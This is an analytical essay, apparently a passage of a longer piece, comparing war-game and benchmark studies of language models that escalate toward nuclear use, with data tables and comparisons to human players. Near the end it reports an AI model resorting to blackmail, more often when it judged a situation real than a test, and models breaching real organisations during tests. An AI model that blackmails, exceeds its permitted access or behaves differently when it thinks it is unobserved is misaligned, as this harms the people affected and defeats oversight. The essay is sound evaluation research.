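GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often in scenarios with a deadline. When there was no deadline, it reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of six appearances and lost all four of its games against the other models. In scenarios with a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. In one of these games, two countries competed for rare mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would win all the deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and ordered a limited nuclear strike,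 reasoning that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

Time pressure may not explain the model's recklessness, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening descriptions. One said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". Another said that when the alternative was national destruction, "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. To do that, he would have to run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

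Gemini's one deliberate choice of all-out war came in the first of those two scenarios, whose prompt also said that success required decisive nuclear action. The choice shows that Gemini would act on such a description, but not that it would use nuclear weapons in a crisis where the intelligence was doubtful and several courses of action might work. In the same scenario, Claude noted significant gaps in the intelligence and began by returning to its starting positions.

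### Predicting an opponent from its past

The models' predictions are more relevant to the argument about pattern recognition than their choices are. In one game, GPT-5.2 had spent 18 turns mostly announcing strong measures and taking weaker ones. Gemini predicted from this pattern that GPT-5.2 would go no further than all-out conventional war on turn 19. GPT-5.2 chose the campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule then made worse. In another game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won.

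Payne calls this pattern recognition that stopped working when the behaviour behind it changed. The change was a small distribution shift within a single game. GPT-5.2 had shown restraint in earlier turns, when it could still recover later, but in the last turns it no longer could. A player that understood its opponent's incentives would have seen that a losing side with no time left had less reason to be careful.

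The language models did partly model their opponents. Before another defeat, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted a threat instead of an attack. Claude also used its opponents' expectations against them. Its actions low on the escalation ladder matched its announcements 84% of the time, but most of its nuclear actions went further than it had announced. This looks more like planning around another player's beliefs than repeating a familiar move.

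People make Gemini's mistake too. Before the October 1973 war, Israeli intelligence had seen Egyptian forces gather for exercises several times without attacking, and judged the latest build-up to be another exercise. Gemini's error is therefore evidence that models can rely too much on a pattern, but not that people would have done better in the same game, since no people played it.

### Why no model made a concession

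In about 650 choices, the models never chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting positions, which they did in 6.9% of their choices. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation hard for models to learn, or that they treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

The rules provide a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the choices was bigger. A side won outright with a lead of five points, and a concession would nearly always move it further from that lead. Backing down also had bad consequences in the descriptions. In one, allies would defect if the leader looked weak, and in another, any retreat by the declining power would lead to challenges all over the world.

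Payne's game also couldn't represent a bargain like the one that ended the Cuban crisis, because one side's gain was always the other's loss. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev removed the Soviet missiles from Cuba, which made both sides safer. In the game, a side could even win by launching against the enemy's capital, because unless both sides launched on the same turn, the winner was whoever had enough territory afterwards.

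A model that understood these rules and was trying to win would behave much as these models did. A human player who destroys a city in a board game isn't necessarily a dangerous person, and it isn't obvious why we should judge a model differently for disregarding the imaginary people in these cities. It is still odd that the models never made even a token concession, because some would have given up very little. Having people play the same game could show whether this is odd by human standards.

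### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a conflict. In one, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model is an adviser and recommends one of five actions: no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers changed which country was deciding and added sentences to some scenarios, producing 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times.

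| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.75% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.65% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.93% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 0.98% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.74% | 36% | 20% |
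| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.89% | 37% | 27% |

The first two columns are shares of answers about escalation, and the last two are shares of those prompts. Threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats.

Across all eight models, the five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its most common answer to each prompt 84.5% of the time would still give five matching answers on only about 43% of prompts (0.845⁵). It would give at least four matching answers on about 83%, but the models did so on only 67%. The instability is therefore uneven, with very consistent answers to some prompts and nearly evenly split answers to others.

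The test's design caused some of the disagreement. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and the researchers kept this randomness and shuffled the options each time. Removing the randomness would make a model's answers more consistent but no better. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Restraint in one area didn't carry over to others. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it advised against cooperating on arms control in 54% of its answers on that subject. At least 99% of the time, each model advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them.

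### Changing the country

Jensen and colleagues also ran something close to the test of changed parts and surfaces, keeping a scenario the same and changing only the name of the country making the decision. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. GLM's figures were 55% and 13%.

A country's name carries information about its forces, enemies and stated policies. If it were only a surface detail, the models would have failed badly by giving different advice for different countries. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which is a good reason to give different advice. The researchers decline to call the differences bias because that would require knowing what an expert would recommend for each country, and they did not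 collect experts' answers.

Adding sentences to the prompt about national survival being at stake and officials favouring a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. The share of nuclear answers rose from 16% to 24% for DeepSeek and from 13% to 17% for GPT-5.2, but changed little for Gemini. Stronger language might have a larger effect. A model is a worse adviser if its advice changes because someone favours a strike, since someone usually favours one in this kind of crisis.

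### Why the two studies look so different

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's role | National leader | Adviser |
| Opponent | Another model, which may also escalate | None |
| Options | 30, ten of them nuclear | Five, two of them nuclear |
| Length | About 16 turns on average | One answer |
| Reward | Territory for the more forceful side | None |
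| Main figure counts | Games in which it happened at least once | Individual answers |

The last row accounts for much of the gap. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at least once in 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). With two such models playing, at least one would use them in 48% of games.

By Payne's figures, between 4% and 9% of the 658 choices in his 21 games were at the level of limited nuclear use or above. He counts 28 such choices before the last turn of a game, and at most 32 more could have come on a last turn, because only 32 appearances reached that level at all. This rate per choice is much closer to the rate of under 2% in the other study than to 95%.

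GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and counting methods don't fully explain the difference in its results. Counted the same way, between about 2.5% and 6% of its choices in the games were at that level, though some were only threats. As an adviser, it recommended nuclear use less than once in 10,000 answers.

The design of the games probably explains most of the remaining difference between the studies. When GPT-5.2 played against itself with no deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, which is similar to the restraint it showed as an adviser. It became aggressive when it had an aggressive opponent, a losing position and no turns left. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most, but a model's answers to single questions are clearly a poor guide to what it will do after ten turns of threats.

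### What people choose

If the argument about machines is right, people should show more restraint, but the evidence on that depends heavily on who is asked. In 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey of Americans about an imagined war with Iran. Respondents could continue a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or end the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. About 56% preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians. When it would kill 2 million, about 48% still preferred it, and nearly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered it.

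Multiplying the death toll by twenty reduced support by only about eight points. Horror at mass killing therefore restrained these respondents much less than the argument assumes, at least in a questionnaire.

Officials have been more careful than the models. Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 war games that American policymakers and officers played between 1958 and 1972. He reported in 2018 that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. The players had spent their careers thinking about war, and argued face to face with colleagues who would remember their recommendations.

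Neither group faced the same choices as the models. The survey offered two options, one of which saved American lives by using a nuclear weapon, while Jensen and colleagues always offered a way to avoid escalation. Comparing 56% with 2% would therefore exaggerate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons relative to models, and comparing Payne's 95% with the caution of officials has the opposite effect. The claim that language models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons has not been directly tested.

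Early attempts by the US military to replace human players with computer models made war games more "rational" and increased nuclear use, according to research cited by Lamparth and colleagues. The suggested explanation is that computers lack empathy and moral values. That may be so, but those programs were also built to maximise whatever their designers chose to value. If the designers had not included the harm of killing civilians, a program would not account for it, and neither would a person with the same instructions and no conscience.

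### Whether a game predicts a crisis

A model may treat an invented crisis as fiction. Its training text contains many Cold War novels, war games and essays on strategy in which leaders escalate towards nuclear war because the story or the theory requires it. The leaders in Payne's games also resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. If a model continues such a story in the expected way, that doesn't necessarily show what it would advise a real government to do.

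He replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same leaders and scenarios, so the Cold War setting can't have determined their choices. The differences do show that the setting didn't determine the choices completely, but it could still have influenced them, because models with different training may respond to the same story in different ways.

Researchers could look for signs that a model distinguishes tests from real use. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. This suggests that models can often recognise a test when asked, but it doesn't show that they do so unprompted during a war game.

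A model may not be more restrained when it thinks the danger is real. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, similar to the blackmail scenarios in its emotion study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that this was a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written and didn't control what it believed, so the belief may not have caused the difference. The distinction between tests and real situations also matters outside war games, since Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests.

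Human players face no real stakes in these games either. It is therefore fair to compare people with models if both play the same game, but the results are a poor predictor of what either would do in a real crisis.

### Asking for advice

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model is therefore more likely to advise on such a decision than to make it. In that role, unstable advice may be a bigger problem than aggressive advice.

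The same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 24% of the escalation prompts. An officer who asked once would see a single recommendation, confidently explained, and would not know that asking again might reverse it. Small changes in the request can also change the recommendation. Jensen and colleagues cite one study in which rewording a military scenario changed models' decisions, and another in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

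Software could ask a model the same question 20 times, in several wordings, and show the officer how the answers varied. If the model recommended a nuclear threat in 11 of 20 answers, the officer would know that its answers were almost evenly split. This would be cheap and take little time, even in a crisis. As with the medical questions, repeating the question wouldn't catch a model that was consistently wrong, and an officer in a hurry might look only at the most common answer.
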